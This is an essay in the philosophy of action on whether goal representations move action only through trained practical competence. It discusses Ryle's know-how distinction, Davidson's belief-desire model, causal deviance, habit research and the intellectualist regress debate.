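# Whether beliefs, desires and mental images move action only through trained skill

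## The claim, and three questions it combines

The philosophy of action studies what people do on purpose and how their states of mind bring it about. Most theories start from beliefs, desires and intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether these states can produce action by themselves, or only in someone who also has a practised ability to carry them out. A related dispute in the theory of knowledge is about whether that ability is a kind of knowledge of facts. Both disputes owe much of their modern form to Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case. According to Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, this view remained a largely unquestioned orthodoxy until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked it in 2001.

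Suppose Ruth and Tom want to play the same minuet on the piano. Each has memorised which keys to press with which hand, when to press them and how long to hold them, and could write all of this out without a mistake. Ruth, who has played for ten years, plays the minuet. Tom, who has never touched a piano, finds the opening notes, loses track of his left hand while he looks for the next key with his right, and stops in the second bar. Given an afternoon, he might pick out the melody with one finger, far too slowly, but that is not what he set out to do.

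Ruth and Tom have the same goal representation, a belief, desire, intention or mental image that specifies an outcome or action for the agent to bring about. Both want and intend the same thing, and they may hear the same minuet in their heads. Ruth also has a practical competence, which is a standing ability to carry out a kind of action reliably and adjust it to circumstances. If a key sticks or a violinist playing with her slows down, she changes her touch or tempo and keeps playing.

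Tom has plenty of information of the kind that fits on a list. This is propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is the case, such as his knowledge that the right hand begins on D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of knowing that Turin is in Italy, and contrasts it with knowing how to play the piano or make a pie. Someone who knows how to do something has know-how, and Tom has none for the piano. The term leaves open whether know-how is an ability, knowledge of facts or both. Ryle used chess to separate know-how from propositional knowledge. A boy who can recite the rules accurately but do nothing else does not know how to play, while a boy who regularly makes permitted moves and objects to his opponent's forbidden ones does, even if he cannot state the rules.

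### Ability, know-how and habit

An example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, which both Cath and the Stanford Encyclopedia retell, suggests that know-how is more than ability. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking does it. Joe cannot stand the way she taps the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing whenever she smokes, but he does not mind the smoke itself. Susie annoys Joe every time she tries, so she has the ability, yet she does not know how to annoy him, because she is wrong about how she does it.

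Whether someone can keep know-how after losing the ability is less settled. If Ruth lost her arms, she could no longer play the piano, but Stanley and Williamson said in 2001 that such a pianist would still know how. Cath reports a common reply, that she keeps the ability in the relevant sense because she would still succeed in normal circumstances, which include having arms. Practical competence is a standing capacity in roughly this sense, so Ruth has it even when she is asleep or a hundred miles from a piano.

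Ryle thought it a serious mistake to treat a competence like Ruth's as a bundle of habits, even though habits are also standing tendencies that come from repetition. He held that people form habits by drill, until each performance is a copy of the one before, and that training in a skill includes plenty of drill but also develops the pupil's own judgement, so that earlier performances change later ones. A recruit learns to slope arms until he can do it without thinking, but nobody expects him to read a map that way. Most adults walk along a pavement without minding their steps, whereas a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind tests each step, saves effort and keeps any new trick that works.

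A third player, Nora, has drilled this one minuet on this one piano until she can play it automatically, but she falls apart when anyone asks her to play it more slowly. A listener might not be able to tell her performance from Ruth's. Ryle accepted this consequence of his view. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by skill, we have to look at his other shots, how he shoots when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and the advice he gives his neighbour. Likewise, Nora and Ruth differ in what each would do if conditions changed.

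Hertzberg (2023) argues in *Acting Automatically* that Ryle ran together two senses of "automatic", and that his dichotomy between skill and habit dissolves once they are kept apart. Ruth does do a great deal at the keyboard without deliberating. But papers on both sides of the debate over whether skill depends on factual knowledge deny that this means an expert acts from habit. *Troubles with intellectualism*, which argues against that dependence, treats fluent guitar playing as an expression of rational understanding. *The intelligent reflex*, which defends the role of factual knowledge, says it is a misconception that automatic components in an athlete's performance show the athlete to be acting from habit. For present purposes, the capacity to adjust is enough to distinguish skill from habit, even if many real cases fall in between.

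### What the competence claim asks

The competence claim holds that goal representations move action only through trained practical competence. Ruth can act on her wish to play because she has trained, while Tom lacks the training to act on his. The case makes the claim attractive but doesn't establish it, since Tom intentionally sat down, reached for the keyboard and pressed several keys. A defender of the claim will say that he used competences he does have, for sitting, reaching and pressing. That may be true, but the defender still has to show that Tom acquired these by training and that they resemble Ruth's. The claim combines three questions, and a philosopher can consistently say yes to one and no to another.

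**Does a goal representation need a competence whenever it produces action?** The answer depends on how the action is described. Ryle imagined a drunkard at the chessboard who makes the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. Most of his other moves break the rules, and he could not explain this one. He meant to move the piece, which required some command of his hand. But he had no competence at upsetting the plan, and the spectators put his success down to luck. The claim that agents need a competence for everything they bring about would therefore be false, and defenders usually restrict it to what agents do intentionally. Cath finds theorists on both sides of the know-how dispute who accept the restricted principle that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Without some restriction, the principle would also cover digestion, which is grammatically something people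 do, though nobody knows how to do it.

**Must the competence come from practice, or can it be innate?** In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) contrast telling the orientation of lines, a basic ability that needs no instruction, with returning a tennis serve, which everyone has to learn. They add that being skilled at anything requires having trained past one's baseline, even where the basic ability is innate. On that definition skill is always trained, but a goal representation might still work through something unlearned instead of skill.

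People describe ants as knowing how to carry food back to the nest. If ants have this capacity without practice and also represent the nest as a goal, then the word "trained" in the competence claim is a mistake. Both conditions are open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reply that behaviour can be goal-directed without having the same kind of psychological explanation as human action, which people can revise for reasons. A mixed answer is also possible. In *Exposing the background*, Hutto (2012) distinguishes a deep, biological layer of the capacities behind thought and action from a local, cultural one.

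**Is the competence something other than a further representation?** Perhaps Ruth gained more knowledge in ten years. For each passage, she may now know of a certain way of moving her hands that it is a way for her to play it. Her competence would then consist in something she represents and Tom does not, and it would be a mistake to treat them as equally well informed. This is the position of intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. Intellectualism has to explain cases like Cath's Stephanie, who has never tried the violin but watches someone play and knows that *that* is a way to play it, yet seems not to know how to play. Intellectualists often respond that the practised player represents the same way of playing under a practical mode of presentation, which puts her in a position to do it, as watching or describing the task does not.

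Anti-intellectualism is the view that know-how is not a kind of propositional knowledge. Ryle compared skill to the brittleness of glass. To call glass brittle is to say what would happen if something struck it, and to call Ruth skilled is to say what she would do under an indefinitely wide range of conditions. Skill in this sense is not an event, inner or outer, so it is not an extra instruction that Ruth consults. But anti-intellectualists need not go as far as Ryle. The motor system may plan and control movement using motor representations, which philosophers usually think are not sentence-like. Someone who locates Ruth's competence in these representations denies that it is propositional but still treats it as a further representation.

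### The trivial reading and the contentious ones

On one reading, the claim is that goal representations need something else to move the body, which nobody disputes, including intellectualists. If the nerves to Ruth's hands failed, no belief, desire or image would produce a note. Critics of intellectualism object that a player must still apply her knowledge to the passage in front of her. One intellectualist reply, which Cath traces through Stanley and Krakauer back to Jerry Fodor in 1968, is that automatic, non-intelligent mechanisms apply it. If such a mechanism were called a competence, the competence claim would mean only that no body moves without some mechanism.

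The claim becomes contentious if the competence is part of what makes the act intelligent. Ryle observed that we don't call a well-regulated clock or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, though both perform well. A skilled person applies standards while acting and is ready to notice and correct lapses. Endorsing Clausewitz's strategic principles doesn't make a soldier a shrewd general either, since he must also be competent to apply them. If this is right, what is good about Ruth's playing, including her recovery when a key sticks, is the exercise of her competence, and an explanation that cites only her desires and beliefs leaves that out. Ryle supported the point with a regress argument, which relies on the premise that a person can apply a truth well or stupidly. Those who appeal to automatic mechanisms try to resist this step by arguing that an act can be intelligent even if the process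 that applies knowledge to it is not.

Another contentious reading is that the intention itself depends on competence, because a state does not count as an intention, or has no definite content, unless the agent already has suitable capacities. The American philosopher John Searle called these capacities the Background. Schmitz (2013), in *Social Rules and the Social Background*, describes them in general terms as non-representational and unconscious dispositions behind thought, meaning and language. Steiner (2009), in *Quel Arrière-plan pour l'esprit?*, says they give mental representations a precise content, though he thinks Searle's description of the notion is inadequate to its task. On this view, Tom can intend to play a minuet because he can already handle objects, follow a tune and take part in a practice in which pressing keys counts as making music. If he had no such capacities,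 it would be hard to say what made his state an intention to play a minuet. The view need not imply that he must be able to play the piece before he can intend to play it, but its defenders need to explain how much capacity an intention requires.

Tom's failure bears on these two readings differently. He formed his intention but went wrong in carrying it out, so the case is at least some evidence that intelligent performance takes more than a correct list of instructions. It provides little evidence about whether intentions themselves depend on capacities. Testing that would require an agent who intended something despite lacking the relevant capacities altogether, and such an agent is hard to describe.

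### How four positions answer

The belief-desire model explains an action as caused by a desire for an end together with a belief about how to reach it. Its best-known statement is Donald Davidson's 1963 essay. According to the summary in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, an agent's reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Ruth and Tom can share both the attitude and the belief.

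The other rows of the table are also simplifications. In *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, Kremer reads Ryle as offering a third way between intellectualism and anti-intellectualism, although later writers usually treat him as the founder of anti-intellectualism. Intellectualists differ among themselves about skill. Stanley and Krakauer hold that it requires both knowledge of facts and motor acuity, which is the precision with which a person executes the movements she has selected. They allow that acuity may not require such knowledge. In *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson take skills to be dispositions to know.

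| Position | Does action need a competence? | Must it come from practice? | Is it other than a further representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire model | Only in the trivial sense of a body in working order | No commitment | No commitment; belief and desire carry the explanation |
| Ryle | Yes, for intelligent action | Yes, from training and not from drill alone | Yes, a disposition with indefinitely varied exercises |
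| Background-capacity views | Yes, even for having an intention with definite content | Not entirely; some capacities are biological and others cultural | Yes, the capacities are non-representational |
| Intellectualism | Yes, intentional action needs know-how | Skill does; some know-how can come from reading instructions | No for know-how; motor acuity may be an exception |

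## The view that belief and desire are enough to explain action

On the belief-desire model, practice plays no special part in producing an action. When Davidson published his 1963 essay, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gave a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. Davidson was mainly responsible for reversing that consensus, and many people now think the causal view is obviously true.

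### Reasons as causes

In Davidson's main example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson held that the man does one thing, which can be described in four ways. His desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it doesn't explain why he alerted the prowler. So a reason explains an action only under some of its descriptions.

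Davidson held that a favourable attitude and a belief together explain an action, and he called the pair the action's primary reason. The belief must be about the action under the relevant description. The attitude can be a lasting moral conviction or a sudden whim. Davidson said a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing it worth doing. Davidson also argued that the primary reason causes the action.

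The main argument for this thesis is about what it means to act because of a reason. When a driver's arm goes up as he approaches a turning, the movement alone doesn't make it a signal, since a spasm could have produced the same movement. Butterfill's *Philosophical Theories of Action* contrasts two falls downstairs that look alike. One person trips, while Buster, who has noticed how much sympathy the accident attracted, expertly throws himself down. Having a reason to signal isn't enough either, because the driver may have known that he ought to signal but raised his arm to wave to a friend. According to Davidson, he raised it in order to signal only if his reason for signalling caused him to raise it. On this view, the movement's inner cause makes it a signal rather than a spasm or a wave.

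The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses the name "Davidson's Challenge" for a problem facing anyone who denies that reasons are causes, which is to explain how the reason someone acted on differs from the other reasons they had. For example, Larry would like a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and thinks he could get both at Gus the Barber's, but he goes there for the haircut. Some philosophers answer that explanations of action cite goals instead of causes. On their view, a woman eats asparagus for her health if she would have eaten it even without liking the taste, but would not have eaten it if it had been unhealthy. A causal theorist will ask what makes these conditionals true, if it isn't the influence of her attitudes. Defenders of the goal-based view reply that the purposive structure of action makes them true, and they treat that structure as basic.

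Davidson also faced an objection from A. I. Melden, who argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas a wish to signal is part of what makes an arm movement a signal. Davidson replied that two events can be distinct even when our description of one mentions the other. Nobody can have sunburn without having been in the sun, yet the sun still causes the burn. Other critics objected that causes require laws, and that no law links, for example, threats to giving in. Davidson agreed that no precise law connects reasons with actions. But he argued that someone who watches a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if she can't predict which blows will break which windows.

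### Attempts and successes

This account introduces competence late, if at all. Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, describes a standard example in which someone wants water, believes there is a bottle in the fridge and reaches for it. The belief and the desire explain the reaching whether or not the fridge contains any water. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on what is in the fridge, not on the person's psychology. Pavese rejects this picture and says it assumes that an action can be split into a mental attempt and the outside conditions needed for success.

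A defender of the model can count practical competence among the conditions for success. Ruth and Tom both want to play the minuet and have the same beliefs about which keys to press, which explains why each sits down and starts. Ruth's training, like her working muscles and a piano in good order, helps explain why she succeeds in playing it. Hornsby, in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*, compares abilities to the oxygen in a room where a short circuit starts a fire. The fire needs oxygen, but people explaining it usually mention only the short circuit.

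Paul Churchland's attempt to state the model as a law explicitly included competence alongside belief and desire. He proposed that a person will do something if she wants an outcome, believes that doing it is the best way to bring the outcome about, has no overriding want, knows how to do it and is able to. Davidson's main objection was that someone could meet all these conditions and still do nothing, because she never put the want and the belief together, just as people sometimes fail to draw a conclusion that follows from what they believe.

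Hornsby uses the comparison with oxygen to argue that abilities belong in a causal explanation. She says it would be a sort of magic if someone did something intentionally just because she had a desire and a belief. She also describes cases in which ability seems to do more than allow an attempt to succeed. A woman on her way home from work has to see that the bus is there, move towards it and step on, and she acts on beliefs she didn't have when she set out. Her ability to get home includes picking up and using such beliefs, while oxygen keeps a fire burning but has no comparable role in directing it. The belief-desire theorist can reply that once the woman sees the bus, her new belief and her standing desire to get home explain the next step. That seems right for each step, but acquiring these beliefs throughout the journey depends on a competence.

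### Basic actions

Even an attempt requires some ability, because it consists of something the agent does. As Davidson pointed out, trying to turn on the light may just be flipping the switch. The agent flips the switch by moving his finger. If every step required a further belief about how to do it, he would need indefinitely many beliefs before he could do anything. The series has to end in a basic action, which the agent does directly and not by doing something else.

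Davidson called these actions primitive. He thought that they were the only actions there are, and that they were all bodily movements, apart from mental acts such as deciding. When a queen moves her hand so that poison runs into the king's ear, she has done everything she needs to do to kill him. "Killing the king" is another description of that movement.

Tying a shoelace seems to be a counterexample. Most people can't describe how their fingers move when they do it, and may not be able to make the movements without a lace. Davidson answered that an agent always knows what her body is doing under some description, even if it's only "moving my fingers in just the way required to tie my shoelaces". He wrote that when he speaks, he moves his mouth and muscles "as I know how to do". Davidson thus mentions know-how in describing a basic action, but he doesn't say there what that knowledge consists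 in.

McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, suggests that desire can produce a basic movement without a belief about means. Someone who wants to flex his index finger just flexes it. He needn't believe that contracting certain forearm muscles is a good way to do so, even if he is an expert on the hand. McGinn says that mind and body are wired, innately or by learning, to turn the desire into movement. He means this as a criticism of the belief-desire model. But Davidson's definition requires only that the agent believe his action is of the kind he wants, and a man who wants to flex his finger and takes himself to be flexing it meets that requirement. On either account, the desire moves his finger without a plan for moving it.

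If the wiring is innate, some desires would move the body without training, which is a problem for the competence claim. Swallowing is a plausible example. If the wiring is learned, a defender of the claim can say that it is a trained competence, even if McGinn calls it something else. Learning can also change which actions are basic. Hornsby thinks that walking is something people are simply able to do, although it consists of lifting and lowering each leg in turn. A dancer who learned a routine motion by motion may now perform it without remembering the sequence. Ruth can perhaps play a whole scale in this way, while Tom has to find each key. They would then have the same desire and the same beliefs about the keys, but Ruth's desire could set off much longer stretches of playing. The model is compatible with this difference but doesn't explain it.

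### Causal deviance

Davidson himself gave a counterexample to a simple causal theory in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He has a reason to let go, and it causes his hands to open, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers use the term "causal deviance" for cases like this, where the right attitudes cause the right movement in the wrong way.

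Deviance can also occur after the agent has acted. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Pavese discusses Mary, who plants a bomb in her uncle's house and presses a button to set it off. A security satellite intercepts the signal and sends her uncle a warning, whose frequency happens to detonate the bomb. Both killers meant to kill their victims, but neither did so intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the promising suggestion that, for an action to be intentional, events must follow the agent's plan. This explains the first case well, since the gunman's plan did not involve pigs. It less clearly explains the second, since Mary had no idea how the device worked and planned only that pressing the button would detonate the bomb. Pavese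 thinks Mary's killing of her uncle was unintentional because she lacked knowledge.

Davidson's climber is a different sort of case, because his want and belief loosen his hold by unnerving him. Davidson considered requiring that they first make him want to loosen his hold, but saw that this new want could also move his hands in the wrong way. Many later theories put an intention between the reasons and the movement. Michael Bratman argued that desires don't settle what someone will do. A person can want clean teeth, and believe that this requires a trip to the dentist, without intending to go. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* points out that causal theories don't depend on Davidson's pair of belief and desire, because they can appeal to an intention or plan. But an intention to let go could also unnerve the climber and loosen his hold.

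Davidson held that the attitudes must cause the action in the right way, but he despaired of saying what that way was. Others have tried. One group of proposals requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The nervous climber's hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, whereas someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted. Harry Frankfurt argued that we should ask whether the agent is guiding the movement while it happens, instead of looking at what came before it. In Kieran Setiya's version, a desire has to set off the behaviour and then keep guiding it towards the desire's object. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the proximate cause of the movement, so that nothing like a fit of nerves can come between them. Some philosophers look to motor representations for the missing connection.

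Requiring sensitivity and guidance brings back much of what the model had left in the background. To let go intentionally, the climber needs hands that would respond if the rope were sticky. Ruth also has a capacity to adjust to circumstances when she is at the piano, and Nora lacks it. The 1963 account explained action by attitudes and ordinary causation. If the causation must run through a capacity to control movement, that capacity helps to make the event an action, and comparing it to oxygen understates its role.

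Davidson could accept some of this, since he came to think that his account did not define acting with an intention. Its achievement was to explain such action without adding mysterious acts of will, and it might do that even if nobody could specify the right causal route. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's pessimism about specifying that route and notes that causal theories of other intentional phenomena face similar trouble. A defender of the model can also agree that action requires control but deny that the control must come from training. Letting go of a rope on purpose takes very little control, and people can do it without being taught to climb. The climber example is therefore a reason to think that goal representations work through a capacity for control, but it doesn't show whether that capacity is learned.

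### Fast responses, skills and habits

In *Explaining our Actions* (2025), Peter Carruthers raises a different objection to the model, which is that it leaves out much of what people do. *Which actions?* lists fast responses in sport, habits, actions that come directly from emotion, such as turning to run from a sudden threat, and the detailed movements within everyday skills, which are guided by a visual pathway in the brain called the dorsal stream. *Habits, Skills, and Know-How* (Carruthers, 2025) adds many acts of speech. He holds that people don't perform such actions for reasons, and that beliefs and desires don't produce them through a decision.

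Carruthers's main example is a professional tennis player who starts to return a serve before he is conscious of where the ball is going. Afterwards the player may say that he saw heavy topspin coming to his forehand and decided to hit the ball down the line. Carruthers thinks this is almost certainly false if "saw" means conscious sight and "decided" means an executive decision. He says that people readily interpret their actions in light of their goals, and so they don't notice how much of what they do falls outside the belief-desire model.

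This is a strong objection to the view that reasons have to be conscious and lead to a decision, but Davidson didn't hold that view. He denied that people deliberate whenever they act intentionally, and said that standing purposes and habits shape a long activity such as driving, while the agent adjusts to new information. The player's desire to win the point still explains why he is returning serves at all. In his 1981 theory of slips, Donald Norman proposed that a skilled person has to specify an action only at the highest level, and that its parts then run largely by themselves except at critical choice points. A belief-desire theorist could accept this and say that reasons explain why the player returns the serve, while a trained mechanism produces the details of the stroke.

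But the decision to hit down the line looks like a critical choice point, and the player makes it too fast for conscious sight to guide it. The belief-desire model covers this decision only if the visual state that triggered his stroke counts as a belief about the ball. Calling it a belief means allowing beliefs that the player may be unable to report or reason from at the time. Otherwise, Carruthers is right that the stroke falls outside the model, even though the player's wider goal explains why he is on the court.

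Experiments on habits test the model more directly, because experimenters can remove the desire and see whether the behaviour continues. In the usual design, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then devalues the food, for example by making the rat ill after it eats the food or by letting it eat its fill, and returns the rat to the lever. The lever delivers no food during this test, so the rat can't learn from the test that pressing brings something it no longer wants. A rat that presses to get the food should now press less.

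Adams found in 1982 that extensive training removed this effect, and overtrained rats kept pressing the lever for food that had lost its value. De Wit and Dickinson, quoted in Stephens and Felix's *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* (2020), credit Adams with the first demonstration and say that a number of rodent studies have since replicated it. Balleine and O'Doherty, also quoted there, explain such results by two kinds of learning and find evidence for both in rats and humans. In goal-directed learning, the animal associates a response with its outcome. In habit learning, it associates a stimulus with a response, so the sight of the lever can prompt a press whether or not the animal still wants the food. The two kinds depend on different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

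If the overtrained rat no longer wants the food, a desire for food can't explain why it presses. Trained behaviour can therefore occur without a current goal. A standard view in philosophy is that an action is directed at whatever outcome the agent's intention specifies. Butterfill similarly concludes that habitual processes show this view to be at best incomplete. This leaves open whether they also threaten the causal account of what makes something an action.

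Human slips are easier to reconcile with the model than the rat's pressing. De Wit and Dickinson describe people who set out for a new office and arrive at the old one. Such a person intends to walk to work, so her walk is intentional under that description, even though going to the old office isn't. Davidson treated a man who deliberately spills his coffee, thinking it is tea, in the same way. But it is difficult to find any description of the rat's pressing that matches something it still wants. A defender could say that the press isn't an intentional action and that the model never applied to it. This saves the model but concedes to Carruthers that it covers less behaviour than its supporters tend to assume.

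None of this supports the competence claim, which says that goals need training to move action. In these experiments, more training made the rats' behaviour *less* dependent on their goal. The rats with less training don't show that a goal can move action without any, because they too had learned to press the lever. All the rats could press it, whatever their goal, so to test the competence claim an experimenter would have to keep the goal fixed and vary whether the animal had a trained ability to act on it.

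## Ryle's argument that acting on a representation takes an ability

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined two chess players who have the same information and differ only in ability. The clever player tells his stupid opponent every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent accepts them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. Someone might object that he would play well if he considered the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle answered that a stupid player is unlikely to think of it then, and that if he did so by luck, he might not see how to apply it. Telling him how to apply it gives him one more truth to apply, and the regress argument starts from this point.

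### What Ryle was attacking

Ryle argued against what he called the intellectualist legend, the doctrine that a practical activity is clever or prudent only because the agent accompanies it with an inner act of considering propositions, especially propositions about how to act. In his view, someone who acts intelligently does one thing in a certain manner. Graceful dancing, for example, doesn't contain extra movements that make it graceful.

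Small (2017) argues in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* that Ryle was asking more about action than about kinds of knowledge. In successive chapters of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle asks what makes an action intelligent, what makes it voluntary and what it is to act from a motive. In each chapter he opposes what Small calls causalism, the view that a bodily movement has no such quality in itself but gets it from an inner mental cause. On this reading, Ryle wouldn't have been satisfied with the claim that know-how is a special non-propositional state if that state made movements intelligent by causing them. His objection also applies to the belief-desire model, which likewise explains action by inner causes.

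In 1945 Ryle said he would prove that knowledge-how "cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that", which sounds like a thesis about kinds of knowledge. But Small argues that Ryle used "knowing how" for whatever explains the intelligence of intelligent action. Julia Tanney makes a similar point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. Her puppy Rasteau has learned to sit on command. We can say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should, but nobody would conclude that he has two kinds of knowledge. She concludes that Ryle gave "knowing how" and "knowing that" technical senses to fit the doctrine he was attacking. Ryle does state a thesis about knowledge, but his argument for it depends on a claim about action.

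Some critics have doubted that anyone held the doctrine. Susanne Langer complained in 1951 that Ryle named no adversary, and Stanley has called the view "manifestly absurd". Kremer finds similar positions in G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing, and quotes H. H. Price's remark of 1933 that "there is no such thing as unintelligent action". He also shows that psychologists, economists and political scientists had argued for decades about "intellectualism" and "anti-intellectualism" as accounts of motivation. His evidence that Ryle had this dispute in mind is indirect, and includes books from both sides that Ryle owned, but it is enough to show that Ryle didn't invent his opponent. A modern intellectualist who doesn't hold the doctrine may still escape the argument.

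### Contemplating a proposition

In the best-known passage, from 1949, Ryle observed that people can consider propositions more or less intelligently. If every intelligent operation required an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever begin. Ryle had compared this in 1945 to a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody can borrow any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument from premises like these:

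1. Anyone who does something employs her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowledge of how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To employ her knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate it.
4. Contemplating a proposition is something a person does.

Suppose Ruth plays the minuet. By the first three premises, she must contemplate a proposition about how to play it. Contemplating is also something she does, so she must contemplate another proposition about how to do that, and so on. Since Ruth does play the minuet, at least one premise is false, and Ryle would reject premise 2.

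Carl Ginet rejected premise 3 in 1975. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically. She acts on her knowledge that this will open it, but she needn't put that proposition, or any other, to herself. Stanley and Williamson objected to premise 1, which they found plausible only for intentional actions. A clown uses his know-how when he tumbles on purpose, but a clumsy person who tumbles by accident does not. If the premise covers only intentional actions, the regress stops wherever someone contemplates a proposition without intending to, as a driver may when she brakes for a red light. Alva Noë suggested that such contemplation might be intentional but unconscious. Cath sees no clear reason to think this happens every time people use what they know.

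These replies defeat the argument as a general case against premise 2. Kremer describes a related objection that Ian Gallie made to Ryle in 1948. Gallie argued that if the claim that an intelligent act depends on an intelligent thought is true by definition, the definition is circular and hardly worth refuting. If the claim is a generalisation about practical acts, it need not apply to the thoughts behind them, and no regress follows. Kremer answers that Ryle was attacking something like the circular definition, which philosophers had actually held without stating it clearly enough to see the flaw.

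Ryle anticipated part of Ginet's reply. He knew an intellectualist might say that a skilled but untheoretical chess player acknowledges the maxims implicitly, and he called this a "shuffle". Even a player who acknowledged them openly might play like a fool, so silent acknowledgment can't explain why the skilled player plays well. Ginet's example of opening a door doesn't answer this objection, because almost everyone who knows how the door opens can open it, while the foolish chess player knows the maxims and still plays badly.

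### Employing a proposition

Another version doesn't mention contemplation and requires only that people use what they know:

1. Anyone who does something employs her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowledge of how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. Anyone who employs her knowledge of a proposition also employs her knowledge of how to employ it, which is a distinct state.

If Ruth's know-how is knowledge of a proposition, she needs to know how to use that proposition. By premise 2, this further know-how is knowledge of a second proposition, which she also needs to know how to use.

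Ryle gave a related argument in 1945. If considering a maxim and acting on it are different things, something has to connect them. This go-between must respond to maxims, unlike a mere impulse, and also move the body, which mere theory can't do. If we divide it into a part that contemplates and a part that executes, we need a third part to connect those two, and the problem returns. Ryle thought some philosophers had invented acts of will, or "volitions", to fill this role.

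Intellectualists deny premise 3. Using knowledge may be more like a reflex than an action. Stanley and Robert Stalnaker also deny that knowledge of a fact is inert, since it can consist partly in being disposed to act on the fact. Ryle agreed with some of this. He imagined a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when told how far it is from Henley. Ryle said that such a man no longer knows the distance he recites. Both sides can therefore accept that knowing a fact includes being able to use it. They disagree about whether this ability is part of what it is to know a fact or something such knowledge presupposes.

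Stanley also argues that the regress applies to Ryle's own view. If we need a further ability to use our knowledge of a fact, we should also need one to use an ability, and Ruth's skill would do nothing until something applied it to this minuet. Brian Weatherson, following Jeremy Fantl, replies in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) that skills are dispositions, and that nothing has to come between a disposition and its exercise. If a string is disposed to sound middle C when struck, striking it is enough to produce the note.

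This reply defends Ryle's view, but intellectualists can use it too. If knowledge is partly a disposition, it can stop the regress in the same way, as Weatherson accepts in theory. The employment version therefore doesn't favor either side, but it gives both a reason to think that some state must lead to action without the agent first having to apply it.

### The pupil who cannot infer

Ryle found the same difficulty within reasoning, in Lewis Carroll's story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". In Ryle's adaptation, a pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still can't see that the conclusion follows. So the teacher adds that if the premises and this new statement are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too, and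 keeps accepting new premises without ever drawing the conclusion. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to move from some truths to others, rather than having an extra piece of information. A sharp pupil can do this without having heard of formal logic.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanley replies that the pupil doesn't really understand the premises. If he grasped the word "if", he would be disposed to draw the conclusion. This reply relies on a controversial theory of meaning, and Stanley's co-author Williamson is one of its critics. Even if the theory is true, the reply makes the ability to infer part of understanding the premise, so it doesn't show that the pupil can do without that ability. Carroll's story is therefore a strong argument that a thinker must take some steps in reasoning without adding the rule for them as a further premise.

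The argument's bearing on action is less clear. A similar regress threatens the step from wanting an end to taking the means. But Ryle also applied the point to people who reach a practical conclusion and then don't act on it. He wrote that he often persuaded himself to smoke less while he was filling and lighting his pipe. This shows that being convinced by an argument isn't enough to produce action, but not that an ability was missing, since Ryle was presumably able to put the pipe back in his pocket. Tom at the piano is more like Carroll's pupil, because he wants to go on and can't.

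### Intelligent performances that nobody intends

Stanley and Williamson's reply depends on the fact that people often bring knowledge to mind without intending to. Weatherson answers that people can do things intelligently or stupidly without intending to do them. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is to blame, though people rarely decide to forget. He argues that the following premises lead to a regress:

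1. An intelligent action requires the agent first to trigger a representation of knowledge relevant to it.
2. Triggering a representation, when someone does it well, is an intelligent action.
3. Some public actions, such as making a move in chess, are intelligent.

Stanley rejects premise 2. He says we trigger representations automatically, and that we can do so well or badly but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson offers a counterexample. Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but parties that Jack attends seldom go well, and Jill has invited him. Suzy thinks for a minute, remembers that Jack is away in Ohio, and says it will. It was smart of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to worry about an alien invasion. But she couldn't have chosen to think of Jack unless she was already thinking of him. Weatherson therefore keeps premise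 2 and rejects premise 1.

People need this kind of skill because they can't consider everything that might be relevant. When Oscar Wilde said he wished he had made a certain remark, James Whistler is supposed to have replied, "You will, Oscar; you will." Whistler can't have considered every possible reply and picked the best. Most people can see that the reply is clever, but far fewer could have thought of it, so the skill must lie partly in which replies come to mind.

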